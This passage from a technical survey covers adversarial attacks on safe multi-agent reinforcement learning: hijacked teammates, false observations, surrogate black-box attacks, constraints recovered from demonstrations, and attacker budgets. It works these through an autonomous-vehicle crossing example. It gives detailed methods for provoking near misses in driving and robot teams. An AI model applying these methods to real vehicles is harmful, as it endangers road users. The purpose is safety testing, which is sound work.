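|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.61 | 95.5% |
| Randomly timed | 1.31 / 0.50 | 32% / 0% |
| Strategically timed | 1.31 / 0.56 | 18% / 0% |
| Counterfactual | 1.01 / 0.49 | 19% / 0% |
| Zero-sum | 1.10 / 0.57 | 21% / 0% |

At every step, random actions did about as much damage as the trained policies. Much of the loss probably comes from the team having one fewer useful member. In StarCraft, the hijacked soldier mostly ran away until its teammates were dead and then walked into the enemy. In the navigation task, the hijacked agent under the counterfactual attack sometimes left a landmark just as a teammate arrived at another, and the teammate spent the rest of the episode standing between two empty landmarks.

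Only the second kind of harm is useful for a safety test. A hijacked C that never enters the crossing loses the team its 10 points but makes the crossing safer. The strategies that target teammates are easier to adapt to safety testing, if the attacker maximises the benign vehicles' safety cost instead of the team's lost reward. Changing the teammates' behaviour as much as possible has the same weakness as MAD, because a large change may be a harmless stop.

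### Luring the majority

Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI) gives the hostile team member a direction in which to push the others. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, start from mutual information, a measure of how much the hostile agent's action reveals about a victim's next action. Leaving out the conditions on the state and the victims' current actions, it is

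$$I(a^h_t;a^i_{t+1})=H(a^i_{t+1})-H(a^i_{t+1}\mid a^h_t),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. An attacker that maximises this quantity can cheat by reducing the last term. If C brakes whenever B is about to brake anyway, C's action predicts B's perfectly but has no effect on it. Li and colleagues therefore drop that term, and they replace the first with a measure of how close the victim's predicted action comes to a target.

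A second learner, the targeted adversarial oracle, picks the targets. During training, it sees the full state and learns by trial and error which combination of victim actions would hurt the team most. The hostile agent earns its usual adversarial reward plus λ times the closeness of the victims' actions to these targets, where λ is a fixed weight. During the attack, the hostile agent relies on its own observations, without the oracle. The attacker doesn't need the victims' networks, but training requires the full state and a signal of how badly the team is doing.

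Li and colleagues tried AMI on ten small wheeled robots that had learnt in simulation to gather in one place. The attacker controlled one robot, and they ran each attack method ten times on the real robots. Under the older methods, the hostile robot drove away and the other nine gathered as usual. Under AMI, one of the nine left the group and joined the hostile robot. The score was the distance between all the robots, so a hostile robot could raise it somewhat just by driving off alone. AMI's advantage over each older method was statistically significant, but luring away one robot in nine is a modest influence. AMI also beat the older methods in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In one simulated battle, the victims arrived in two separate groups and then failed to concentrate their fire.

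All of these results measure reward. A cost version would train both the hostile agent and the oracle to maximise the benign agents' safety cost. At the crossing, the oracle might learn that the worst combination is A accelerating while B brakes, and C would learn how to provoke that combination.

### Attacking the agents that come to help

In Cooperative Resistance, described in the previous section, benign agents reduce the harm by adjusting to a compromised teammate. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that targets the agents that make this adjustment. The attack first replaces one random agent's action with the action that the team's value function rates worst. Over the next few steps (three in the main tests), it does the same to the teammates most likely to respond.

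To identify these helpers, the algorithm estimates how much the first attack lowers the team's value, then computes how each teammate's own value function would change if the team learnt from that drop. The teammates whose preferences among actions would shift most become the next targets. A separate network predicts future states so that the algorithm can start the attack when the total drop over all its steps will be large.

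Across six StarCraft battles, a QMIX team won 98.7 per cent of the time without an attack, 78.6 per cent under random attacks and 69.6 per cent under EGA, an earlier method that targets one agent at a time. Under Wolfpack it won 39.4 per cent. On one map, though, the team won 84.4 per cent under Wolfpack and only 72.4 per cent under EGA. Wolfpack also takes over several agents at once, so part of its greater effect may come from the extra control. Lee and colleagues did find that picking helpers by their predicted response did more damage than picking the nearest teammates, which supports the idea behind the attack.

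Wolfpack's results are also win rates. To test safety instead, the attacker would use the cost critic to choose the actions with the highest predicted cost. The result would be hard to interpret in a small team. If the attacker makes B rush and then makes A ignore B, it controlled both vehicles in the near miss, so the near miss isn't evidence about the team's policies. Only costs among agents that the attacker never controlled would count, and the crossing has just one such vehicle left.

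### Hostile vehicles in driving tests

Some researchers test driving policies against a vehicle scripted to behave dangerously. *Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Challenging Scenarios* (2022) tests a safe multi-agent team against a hazard vehicle that brakes hard or runs a red light. In the hardest scenario, five connected vehicles share a crowded motorway with the hazard vehicle and four ordinary cars. Scripted hazards are easy to repeat and explain, but they cover only the dangers their designers thought of.

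A trained hostile agent can adapt to the victim's weaknesses. In *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with a self-driving car that had learnt to evade a braking car ahead. They trained the car ahead and other nearby cars to interfere with it. A filter removed illegal manoeuvres from the hostile cars' options, and a Lagrangian penalty discouraged interference that had no effect. The hostile cars earned reward for reducing distances as well as for crashes, which helps them learn while crashes are still rare. The victim's collision rate rose from 5 per cent of episodes to 85 per cent.

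That figure counts a single car's collisions, so it measures safety more directly than the StarCraft results do, but it doesn't measure a team's safety cost. It also doesn't show how many of the crashes a better driver would have avoided. Crashes may be unavoidable even if the hostile cars drive lawfully, because several cars can box in another without breaking a rule.

### Collisions that no policy could avoid

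The main objection to hostile-agent tests is that a team that fails one may have done nothing wrong, since anyone who controls a car can hit another one. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, examined collisions from three existing methods of generating hostile traffic. They found that a careful driver would have avoided only 7.3, 21.1 or 44.8 per cent of the collisions, depending on the method.

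The easiest way to sort collisions is with rules that assign fault. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) classes a collision as the tested car's fault if that car drove into a stationary car or one ahead of it. The tested car isn't at fault if it was standing still or another car hit it from behind. For most contacts from the side, it is at fault only if it was changing lanes. The attacker's reward can also include such rules. In *AED* (2025), hostile vehicles with limited steering earned reward only for collisions that were the tested policy's fault. Even so, 62.3 per cent of the recorded episodes after training were "ineffective accidents".

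However, a driver who has right of way, and so isn't at fault, may still have had ample time to brake. To test whether a crash was avoidable, Xiao and colleagues record the hostile car's path, put a reference driver in the tested car's place, and run the encounter again. If the reference driver doesn't collide, the original crash was avoidable. Their main reference driver is a model of a "careful and competent" driver from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, with a realistic reaction delay and limits on braking.

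They also trained a generator, CARS, to produce avoidable collisions, and 88.7 per cent of its collisions passed this test. The result depends somewhat on the reference driver, as two other driver models gave 79.7 and 97.1 per cent. All three reference drivers avoided 73.8 per cent of the collisions, and all three failed in only 2.2 per cent. At roundabouts, the 88.7 per cent figure fell to 57.5 per cent. The reference drivers can only brake along the recorded path, which is a poor model of conflicts from the side.

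If the reference driver escapes even once in a replay, that proves the crash was avoidable. If it fails, the crash may still have been avoidable, because a different driver might have escaped.

Replays can also cause collisions themselves if too many vehicles follow recordings. *AETHER* (2026) compared traffic that replays recorded paths with traffic that reacts. Replay produced 200 vehicle collisions that weren't the tested car's fault, and 98 per cent of them were rear-end collisions. The tested car had seldom braked hard beforehand, so the likely cause is that a car following a recording can't slow down for anyone. With reactive traffic, these collisions were much rarer, while collisions that were the tested car's fault hardly changed in number. In a team test, only the hostile agent should therefore follow its recorded path, and the benign agents should keep reacting.

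Another solution is to stop the attacker from creating hopeless situations in the first place. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, estimate from which states the victim can still escape. Let $g(s)$ be above zero when the victim is too close to another vehicle. They define

$$V^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t}\,g(s_t),$$

the worst violation on the way ahead if the victim drives as well as possible from $s$. If $V^*(s)\le 0$, an escape exists. If $V^*(s)>0$, every policy fails. The idea is close to the controlled invariant set that Li and Azizan have their agents learn. The hostile car earns its reward only while the victim's current and next states both allow an escape. Outside that region, training pushes the hostile car to reduce the violation. This produced many near misses and far fewer unavoidable collisions than training without the restriction. The estimate of $V^*$ comes from a neural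 network trained on recorded driving, though, so it can be wrong in situations that the recordings don't cover.

### An avoidable near miss and an unavoidable one

Suppose an attacker has taken over C. All three vehicles approach the crossing, where C would normally pass first, then B, then A. Instead, C stops across B's path. At step 0, when the others can first see C slowing, B is 1.1 metres south of the middle of A's lane, travelling north at 4 metres per second. B brakes as hard as it can, at 4 metres per second squared, and stops 0.9 metres north of the middle of the lane, 2.1 metres from C. At step 3, C drives on, and B follows one step later. C stays at least 2 metres from the other vehicles throughout.

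A drives east at 4 metres per second and can brake as hard as B. In the first episode, A is 6.5 metres from B's path at step 0. It could see B slowing at step 1, but its policy doesn't brake until step 2, perhaps because B never stopped there in training. In the second episode, C has timed its stop so that A is only 4.5 metres away, and A brakes fully at step 1. The reference driver always brakes fully at step 1. These are the distances between A and B in metres:

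| Step | First episode, A's policy | First episode, reference | Second episode, A's policy and reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| **Safety cost** | **3** | **0** | **4** |

The second episode has the higher cost, but only the first exposes a fault in A's policy. If the two kinds of episode were equally common, the mean cost under attack would be 3.5. The reference driver's mean would be 2, so 1.5 of the 3.5 is avoidable by this standard. The tester should report both the avoidable 1.5 and the remaining 2, because if the cost limit were 2, even a careful driver in A would on average be at the limit against this attacker.

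The reference policy must drive sensibly, not just give the lowest count. In the second episode, A could have driven straight on and spent two steps within 2 metres of B instead of four, but it would have passed 0.9 metres from B, which would be a collision between real cars.

How a tester judges the second episode also depends on what a careful driver should notice. A driver who took C's slowing as a warning would brake at step 0 and stop 2.7 metres from B. A tester who thinks A should do the same would call all four near-miss steps avoidable.

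The reference could replace B as well as A, since the question is whether the *team* could have stayed safe. Replacing B makes no difference from step 0 onwards, because B is already braking as hard as it can. B could have helped only by holding back earlier, when C was still driving normally. But if the replay starts early enough, almost any near miss becomes avoidable, because the vehicles could have stayed away from the crossing. The tester therefore has to decide in advance which vehicles the reference replaces and when it takes over. The natural time to take over is when the hostile behaviour first becomes visible.

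Forbidding B to enter A's lane until C has cleared the lane beyond would defeat this attack. But if this rule delayed B by two steps in every clean episode, the team would lose 0.2 points of reward each time. Gleave and colleagues chose games with a winner and a loser partly because even the best policy in a cooperative activity such as driving may be open to exploitation, since it relies on others to behave reasonably.

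## Attacking without access to the policies

The hostile agents in the previous section learn by practising against their victims, so the attacker doesn't need the victims' gradients. An observation attack is harder to build this way, because the attacker has to know how a false reading will change the victim's action. Without the policy, the attacker can train a surrogate, a model that stands in for the victim, and compute the false reading on that. Attacks usually lose some strength when transferred from the surrogate to the real agent, as the reversed-rule attack of Jiang and colleagues did when it had to use an imitation of the victim's policy.

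Each of the three attacks below covers either safety or multiple agents, but not both. One raises the safety cost of a single agent, and the other two lower the reward of a team.

### Recovering a safety rule from demonstrations

In *Vulnerability Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give their attacker recorded episodes of the victim and an environment to practise in. The recordings contain observations, actions and rewards. The attacker has no access to the victim's networks or the safety rule.

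Inverse constrained reinforcement learning recovers a rule from profitable behaviour that the victim avoids. Suppose the attacker has recordings of B at the crossing and trains a learner in B's place to earn as much reward as B did. At first the learner cuts in front of A, which saves time. The attacker then trains a constraint model, ψ, to give a high cost to what the learner does and a low cost to what B does:

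$$\psi\leftarrow\arg\max_{\psi}\ \sum_{j=1}^{k}\big[J_\psi(\pi_j)-J_\psi(\pi_E)\big]-\Omega(\psi).$$

Here $J_\psi(\pi)$ is a policy's expected total cost according to ψ, $\pi_E$ is the victim, $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ are the learners so far, and Ω discourages overfitting. ψ now assigns a high cost to passing close to A, and the attacker retrains the learner to earn its reward without exceeding B's cost under ψ. After several rounds, the attacker can use ψ in place of the safety rule and the learner, $\pi_L$, in place of the victim.

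The attacker also trains a dynamics model, $\hat f$, to predict the next state from the current state and action. During the attack, a gradient search through all three models looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \psi\big(\hat f(s,\ \pi_L(s+\delta))\big).$$

The search looks only one step ahead, whereas a cost critic estimates all future cost. At the crossing, the search could fail to find a change that leads to a near miss three steps later.

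Unlike this formula, the pseudocode also gives the false observation to the dynamics model. The search could then raise the predicted cost just by making A look closer, although the real A has not moved and B may brake harder in response. The supporting theorem assumes that ψ is within ξ of the true constraint everywhere, and concludes that a predicted cost above η means a true cost above η − ξ. It has a similar gap, because it evaluates both costs at the false observation, whereas a near miss depends on where the vehicles really are. A model trained on a safe agent's recordings is also unlikely to be accurate everywhere, since the recordings contain few unsafe states.

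### Results on single robots

Fan and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks with simulated robots trained with PPO-Lagrangian. In two tasks, an ant robot must stay below a speed limit or on one side of a line. In the other two, a ball must stay inside a lane and below a speed limit, or inside a boundary while circling. The attacker had 100 recorded episodes per task. They compared the attack only with attacks that had more access, all of which used the victim's critics. The table gives mean reward / mean safety cost without an attack, and the approximate cost at the largest perturbation budget (0.1 for the ant, 0.2 for the ball).

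| Task | Victim | Surrogate | Victim's cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Velocity | 1,398 / 23.6 | 1,342 / 22.7 | over 65 |
| Ant-Position | 2,066 / 77.9 | 2,068 / 61.4 | 500 |
| Ball-Run | 1,369 / 146.0 | 5,019 / 240.5 | 180 |
| Ball-Circle | 92 / 0.0 | 534 / 118.0 | 70 |

Attacks that used the victim's critics stayed below 40 in Ant-Velocity and below 150 in Ant-Position. In Ball-Run, the Maximum Cost (MC) attack did about as well as the new attack. Fan and colleagues treat the critic-based attacks as upper bounds, but an attacker with more access can always ignore the extra information. If a surrogate attack does more damage, the critic-based attacks did not make full use of the victim's critics. A tester with full access should therefore run the surrogate attack too.

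The victim policies were less safe before the attack than the term "safe policy" suggests. In Ant-Velocity, the cost without an attack was 23.6, above the limit of 20. In Ant-Position, the attack raised the average cost from within the limit of 100 to about five times that limit, which is the clearest evidence that it can make a compliant policy unsafe. However, the violation rates for this task are unreliable. In one setting, Fan and colleagues report a mean cost of 42.2 with 66 per cent of episodes over the limit, but if that many episodes had cost more than 100, the mean would be at least 66.

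### How a poor surrogate can still work

The surrogates for the two ball tasks were poor copies, earning several times the victim's reward and incurring far more safety cost. This can happen because training rewards the learner for earning as much as the victim, not for choosing the same action on each observation. The attack still raised the victims' costs.

One likely reason is that each step of the search uses only the sign of the gradient. In the earlier example of one false reading, the worst reading makes A appear further ahead and faster, which raises the predicted cost from 1.00 to 1.64. A surrogate whose gradient has the right signs leads to the same reading, even if the magnitudes are far off. If the sign for speed is wrong, the attacker lowers A's apparent speed, B brakes at 1.6, and the cost is 1.32. If both signs are wrong, B brakes at 2.8 and the cost falls to 0.36, so the attack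 makes B safer.

Something like this happened when Fan and colleagues used their learned constraint to guide an MC attack. In Ball-Run, the attacked cost was between 133 and 156, and at three of the four budgets it was below the clean cost of 146. In Ant-Position, it was below the clean cost at all four. A cost below the clean level is not evidence of an effective attack, though Fan and colleagues cite these results as evidence that the learned constraint generalises to other attacks.

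Transfer also depends on how the victim learnt. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested camera perturbations on robot policies trained by imitation. The attacks usually did the most damage when the attacker's policy was trained with the same algorithm as the victim's. Across algorithms, they still did more damage than random noise in most cases, though two of the algorithms resisted them better. These tests measured task performance, not safety, but they suggest that a tester should train surrogates with several algorithms, because one failed transfer may only mean that the attacker chose the wrong algorithm.

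The attacker can also use demonstrations of the harmful behaviour instead of the safety rule. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) uses imitation learning from such demonstrations to steer a victim by altering its observations, without white-box access. At the crossing, the attacker could record a car cutting in front of A and train the attack to make B drive the same way.

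### Making agents' observations disagree

Andam and colleagues attack teams with even less information. In their Align attack, the attacker reads and alters observations but never sees an action. Agents that cooperate often observe the same objects, so the attacker trains a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation from those of the others. It then looks for small changes that make the prediction error as large as possible:

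$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|f(o_{-i}+\delta_{-i})-(o_i+\delta_i)\big\|^2,$$

where $o_i$ is agent $i$'s observation and $o_{-i}$ the observations of all the others. At the crossing, A's reading of its own position normally agrees with B's estimate of it. With a limit of 40 centimetres, the attacker can move one forward and the other back, so that they differ by 80.

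The Hadamard attack adds or subtracts ε from the entries of each agent's observation without reading them, following a fixed pattern for each agent. Any two agents' patterns agree in half of the positions and differ in the other half, so the attack pushes the agents' observations in unrelated directions.

Andam and colleagues tested both on 22 tasks that involved gathering food on a grid, moving shelves in a warehouse or fighting StarCraft battles. Align was strongest in the food-gathering tasks where the agents could all see the same objects and had to act together. Hadamard matched or beat Align in several tasks where agents saw only their immediate surroundings, but did little better than random noise in three of the six StarCraft battles. Recording 1,000 steps worked about as well as recording 100,000. At half a second per step, 1,000 steps at the crossing take a little over eight minutes.

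The prediction network also helps the attacker choose victims. When Andam and colleagues attacked only some of the agents, they picked those whose observations were easiest to predict and gave them Hadamard perturbations. This cut the return by an average of 11.5 percentage points more than choosing victims at random in the grid tasks, and by about 6 points more in each of the other two groups of tasks.

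All these results measure reward, and disagreement need not be dangerous. The prediction error is about as large whether B sees A too far forward or too far back. In the example above, shifting A forward by 0.4 metres makes B brake at 1.4 metres per second squared, and shifting it back by the same distance makes B brake at 2.6. Align has the same weakness as maximal action difference (MAD) because it has no information about which shift is worse.

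Andam and colleagues suggest that delay may be enough for a weak attacker. In one grid task, Align lengthened episodes by 6 per cent at the smallest budget and by 286 per cent at the largest. Delay could raise or lower safety cost, since vehicles that wait far apart are safe but vehicles that hesitate in the middle of a crossing spend longer near each other. A tester can check the effect by running both attacks, unchanged, on a safe team and counting the near misses.

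### Choosing one victim at each step

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called AdapAM. It uses reinforcement learning to train a selection policy whose reward is the negative of the team's reward. At each step, the policy uses the global state to choose a single victim and then a harmful action for that victim.

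The attacker needs a false observation that will make the victim take this action. The attacker trains a surrogate for each agent by generative adversarial imitation learning, in which one network learns to imitate the agent and another learns to distinguish the imitation from the original. A gradient search on the surrogate then finds a small change to the observation that makes the harmful action the surrogate's first choice. Like MinMax, AdapAM chooses actions first and observations second. But AdapAM learns from episodes with the real team, so its training already includes the benign agents' responses, and it does not need their critics.

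In eight tasks, Chen and colleagues compared AdapAM with four other attacks, including Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI) and random noise on every agent's observations. These are some of the results for teams trained with QMIX:

| Task | No attack | AdapAM | Noise on all agents | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 8 agents: battles won | 100% | 0% | 6% | 25% |
| StarCraft, 27 agents: battles won | 94% | 28% | 23% | 39% |
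| Football counterattack: reward | 5.21 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Navigation (spread): reward | −547 | −1,059 | −1,057 | −1,006 |

AdapAM beat noise applied to all agents in six of the eight tasks, often narrowly, while altering one agent at a time and making changes less than half as large. It also beat AMI in every task, although AMI controls its agent's actions directly. AdapAM probably benefited from being able to switch victims, which AMI cannot do. Teams trained against a range of attackers did hardly better against AdapAM than ordinary teams, winning between 0 and 29 per cent of their StarCraft and football games, compared with 0 to 28 per cent.

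This attacker needs more access than the label "strict black-box" suggests. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the environment during training, including the victims' actions, and the selection policy requires the global state. To switch victims, the attacker also needs access to every agent's sensors. At the crossing, the agent budget would be 1 at each step, but the attacker would have to compromise all three vehicles beforehand.

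### What an attack on a safe team would need

The simplest way to make AdapAM attack safety would be to reward the selection policy for near misses instead of lost team reward. An attacker who can run the team in a simulator can count near misses directly and needs neither a cost critic nor a recovered constraint. The surrogates could stay the same, but the search would have to target a particular acceleration rather than one of a few discrete actions.

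Attacking is harder with only recordings. Zhu and colleagues suggest using surrogates for the networks that MinMax needs, or estimating gradients from repeated queries, but they tested neither. Querying means trying many slightly different observations at the same moment, which an attacker can easily do with a copy of the software but cannot do with moving vehicles.

Surrogates would need a safety rule that covers several agents at once. Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, point out that earlier methods cannot recover rules such as collision avoidance, which depend on the states of several interacting agents. Their method assumes that each demonstrator's behaviour was locally optimal given the others' behaviour, and solves for constraints consistent with that assumption. Zhang and colleagues prove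 that the unsafe region it recovers lies inside the true one, which would be valuable to an attacker because any state in the recovered region would be a real violation. *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations* goes further and estimates rewards, constraints and policies together.

Errors in the surrogates matter more when the harm depends on several victims. In the earlier case, false readings for B and C each add 0.1 to the predicted cost separately, but 1.0 together. A surrogate critic that adds up each vehicle's effect would predict an increase of only 0.2, so the attacker might not attack. Even if the critic predicts correctly, both readings must work to add the full 1.0. If each succeeds 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both succeed 64 per cent of the time, and the expected increase is 0.64 × 1.0 + 0.32 × 0.1 ≈ 0.67. With three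 victims, all three readings would work only 51 per cent of the time. A weak black-box result against several agents may therefore reflect surrogate error rather than a robust team.

### What published data gives away

Developers may publish recorded episodes so that others can reproduce or check their work. The paired observations and actions are the most useful part for an attacker because they are enough to train a surrogate policy. Deleting the actions gives little protection if the recordings still show each vehicle's speed, because the change in speed between steps reveals how hard the vehicle braked.

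An attacker can learn more about the safety rule from recordings of several tasks than from recordings of one. If B always keeps away from part of the road, it may have no reason to go there, but if vehicles with different destinations all avoid it, a shared rule is a better explanation. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) used this idea to identify constraints that are hard to learn from a single task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a more cautious method, which treats only mixtures of the demonstrated behaviours as safe. An attacker who used it would sometimes aim at behaviour that is merely unusual. For example, if the published vehicles never came closer than 2.6 metres, the attacker might settle for 2.4 metres even though that breaks no rule.

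An attacker without the recordings may still be able to work out the rule. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) infers constraints from the actions of agents that use safety filters, and tests the method on four-legged robots. The method is meant to help robots coordinate without radio links, but a hostile observer could watch the same actions. At the crossing, an attacker could easily guess the 2-metre rule anyway, but would find it harder to learn from the roadside how B responds to a false reading.

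Before publishing data, a tester can measure how much it would help attackers by training surrogates on exactly that data and using them to attack the real team. The tester should compare the resulting safety cost with the costs under random noise and under the white-box attacks. If it is close to the white-box cost, publishing the data would give attackers most of the benefit of stealing the networks.

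## Setting the attacker's strength

The same team can pass a test at one attack strength and fail it at another. With a cost limit of 20, for example, the WCMASAC team on the robot hands would have passed against MinMax-C with one compromised agent (a cost of 13.2) and failed with three (26.3). A tester controls strength through several settings, each with its own unit:

| Setting | Unit | Example at the crossing |
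|---|---|---|
| Agent budget, m | agents | 1: the attacker falsifies only B's readings |
| Perturbation budget, ε | units of the observation, under a stated norm | 0.4: each reading may be off by 0.4 metres or 0.4 metres per second |
| Duration, K | time steps | 4: false readings for two seconds |
| Choice of victims | random, or the most harmful set | B, which crosses both other paths |
| Control share, ρ | probability per step | 0.3: the attacker drives C in about three steps out of ten |
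| Resource budget | energy or money, with a price for each victim | a roadside transmitter with limited power |
| Fault budget, n | faults | 2: C's brakes may fail twice |

### Units and norms

A value of ε is hard to interpret without its units, because simulators often rescale observations. If the crossing's software divides positions by 20 metres and speeds by 10 metres per second, an ε of 0.06 allows errors of up to 1.2 metres in position and 0.6 metres per second in speed.

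The norm determines how the attacker may spread the change over an observation. Zhu and colleagues state their theory for any ℓp norm but use the ℓ∞ norm in their experiments, as Liu and colleagues do. The ℓ∞ norm limits each number separately, so with ε = 0.4 the attacker can shift all six numbers in B's observation by 0.4 at once. The ℓ2 norm limits the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. Those six shifts have an ℓ2 size of 0.4 × √6 ≈ 0.98, so with an ℓ2 limit of 0.4 the attacker could shift all six numbers by only about 0.16 each, and by less if the observation were longer.

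An attack's strength depends on when it happens as well as how long it lasts. Zhu and colleagues analyse an attack that covers only the first K steps. At the crossing, the first near miss comes at step 5, so an attacker limited to four false readings would do better to wait. The agent budget is also ambiguous when an attacker, like AdapAM, can switch victims between steps. A tester should report both how many agents the attacker alters at once and how many it can reach in total.

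When the attacker changes actions instead of observations, ε no longer applies, and the control share takes its place. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each compromised agent the policy

$$\hat\pi^i=\rho^i\,\pi^i_{\text{adv}}+(1-\rho^i)\,\pi^i,$$

where $\pi^i$ is its trained policy and $\pi^i_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's. At ρ = 1 the attacker has seized the agent, and at ρ = 0.3 it chooses about six of the 20 actions in an episode at the crossing. Li and colleagues write this share as ε, so their ε of 0.3 has nothing to do with a sensor error of 0.3.

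### Choosing the victims

Zhu and colleagues choose the compromised agents at random, so a lucky choice of victims doesn't make an attack look stronger than it is. This is fair for comparing attack methods, but it can hide a weak point in the team. Suppose the clean cost at the crossing is 0.5 and the limit is 2. Attacking A adds 0.3, attacking B adds 3.0 and attacking C adds 0.6. The average cost over random victims is 0.5 + 1.3 = 1.8, which is within the limit, but an attacker who picks B raises the cost to 3.5.

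With a small team, the tester can try every set of victims. Three vehicles have seven possible sets, and six agents have 6 + 15 + 20 = 41 sets of up to three. This is impractical for large teams. Li and colleagues prove that choosing the worst *k* of *N* agents is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. They also have to train an attack policy for each candidate set to measure how much harm attacking that set would do.

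Their solution estimates the worst-case value of a set of victims from recordings of normal operation, without training the attack. It then picks victims one at a time, using either reinforcement learning or a greedy rule that always adds the agent whose failure looks most harmful next. The method found more damaging sets than the alternatives in 17 of 18 tasks. Those tests measured lost reward, and the agents whose failure reduces reward the most may not be the ones whose failure causes the most near misses.

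A greedy search is also practical for a six-agent team, where it needs 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 tests instead of 41 to choose three victims. But it can miss coupled victims. In the earlier example, false readings for B and C each add 0.1 to the predicted cost separately and 1.0 together. If a false reading for A adds 0.3 regardless of the others, the greedy search picks A first and then B or C, for a total of 0.4. Testing all the pairs as well would find B and C.

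### Paying for each attack

A fixed agent budget treats all victims as equally easy to attack. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks for Multiple Agent Systems*, give several attackers separate budgets and specify how much of its budget each attacker uses to attack each victim. At the crossing, one roadside transmitter might use little of its budget to attack A and much more to attack C, while the reverse is true for a second transmitter across the road. The number of vehicles under attack then varies from step to step, depending on which attacks fit within the budgets.

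Lu and colleagues consider two kinds of budget. An all-time budget has to last the whole episode, so the attacker can save it for a dangerous moment. A per-step budget refills at every step and can't be saved, like the power output of a transmitter. In their per-step model, the chance of deceiving victim $i$ is

$$\min\Big(1,\ \sum_j \frac{x_{ij}}{d_{ij}^3+0.0001}\Big),$$

where $x_{ij}$ is what attacker $j$ spends on that victim and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. With 8 units to spend, an attacker is practically certain to deceive a vehicle 2 metres away but has only a one-in-eight chance at 4 metres.

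The method computes the best attack by working backwards from the last step, keeping track of the victims' true and believed positions and, for an all-time budget, the budget left. In tests with two victims moving among three locations for five steps, the best attack left the victims with 51 per cent of their normal reward under all-time budgets and 28 per cent under per-step budgets. The all-time result shows little about limited resources, because one attacker's budget of 10 was enough to attack both victims in all five steps, at 1 unit per victim per step. Neither test included a safety cost.

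Another way to ration an attack is to limit how often agents malfunction. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, present MARTA, a training method in which a learner called the Switcher decides at each step whether to make an agent fail, and which one. Each fault has a price, here written ζ. The Switcher tries to lower the team's reward, but a safety tester could have it solve

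$$\max\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(C(s_t,\mathbf a_t)-\zeta\,\mathbf 1[\text{fault at step }t]\big)\Big],$$

where $C$ is the team's safety cost. With ζ = 0.5 and no discounting, a fault at the crossing is worthwhile only if it adds more than half a step under 2 metres. In a grid world with road junctions, Mguni and colleagues found that a higher price led to fewer faults, as intended.

The penalty for each fault is hard to choose when nobody knows what a fault is worth to the attacker, so they also offer a variant with a fixed budget of *n* faults. The Switcher tracks the number of faults it has left, $y$, and bases its decision on both the state and $y$. For example, it can wait if it has two faults left and B is still far from A's path. Their budget covers all training episodes together, whereas a tester would normally set one for each episode. The tester should also state whether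 the budget counts faults or faulty steps, since a fault can last several steps in one version of their algorithm.

Random faults are a weaker test than an attacker that causes the same average number of faults. If C's brakes fail with probability 0.1 at each of 20 steps, they fail twice per episode on average. But about 12 per cent of episodes have no fault, and most faults occur at harmless moments.

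### Published limits on the harm

Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on what a single false observation can do to a single agent. Let $V_C(s)$ be the expected discounted future cost from state $s$ without an attack, and $\tilde V_C(s)$ the same quantity when the attacker falsifies the observation at $s$ only. Then

$$\tilde V_C(s)-V_C(s)\le 2L\epsilon\,C_{\max}\Big(p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

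$C_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost of one step, and $p_s$ is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state next. The constant *L* measures how sensitive the policy is to its input. If the observation changes by a distance ε, the action probabilities change by at most *L*ε in total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. For example, if a false reading raises B's probability of rushing from 10 to 16 per cent and makes no other action more likely, the distance is 0.06.

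In the earlier example of a false reading, B's mean acceleration changed by up to 2 metres per second squared for each unit of ε. If B's actions vary around that mean with a standard deviation of 0.5, *L* is about 1.6. With less random variation, *L* is larger. A policy that always takes a single best action has no finite *L* if that action changes smoothly with the observation, because even a tiny change in the observation moves all the probability to a different action. The bound therefore doesn't cover teams that switch off the randomness after training.

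Zhu and colleagues extend the bound to *m* compromised agents:

$$\tilde V_C(s)-V_C(s)\le 2m^2\epsilon L\,c_{\text{ind}}\Big(p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

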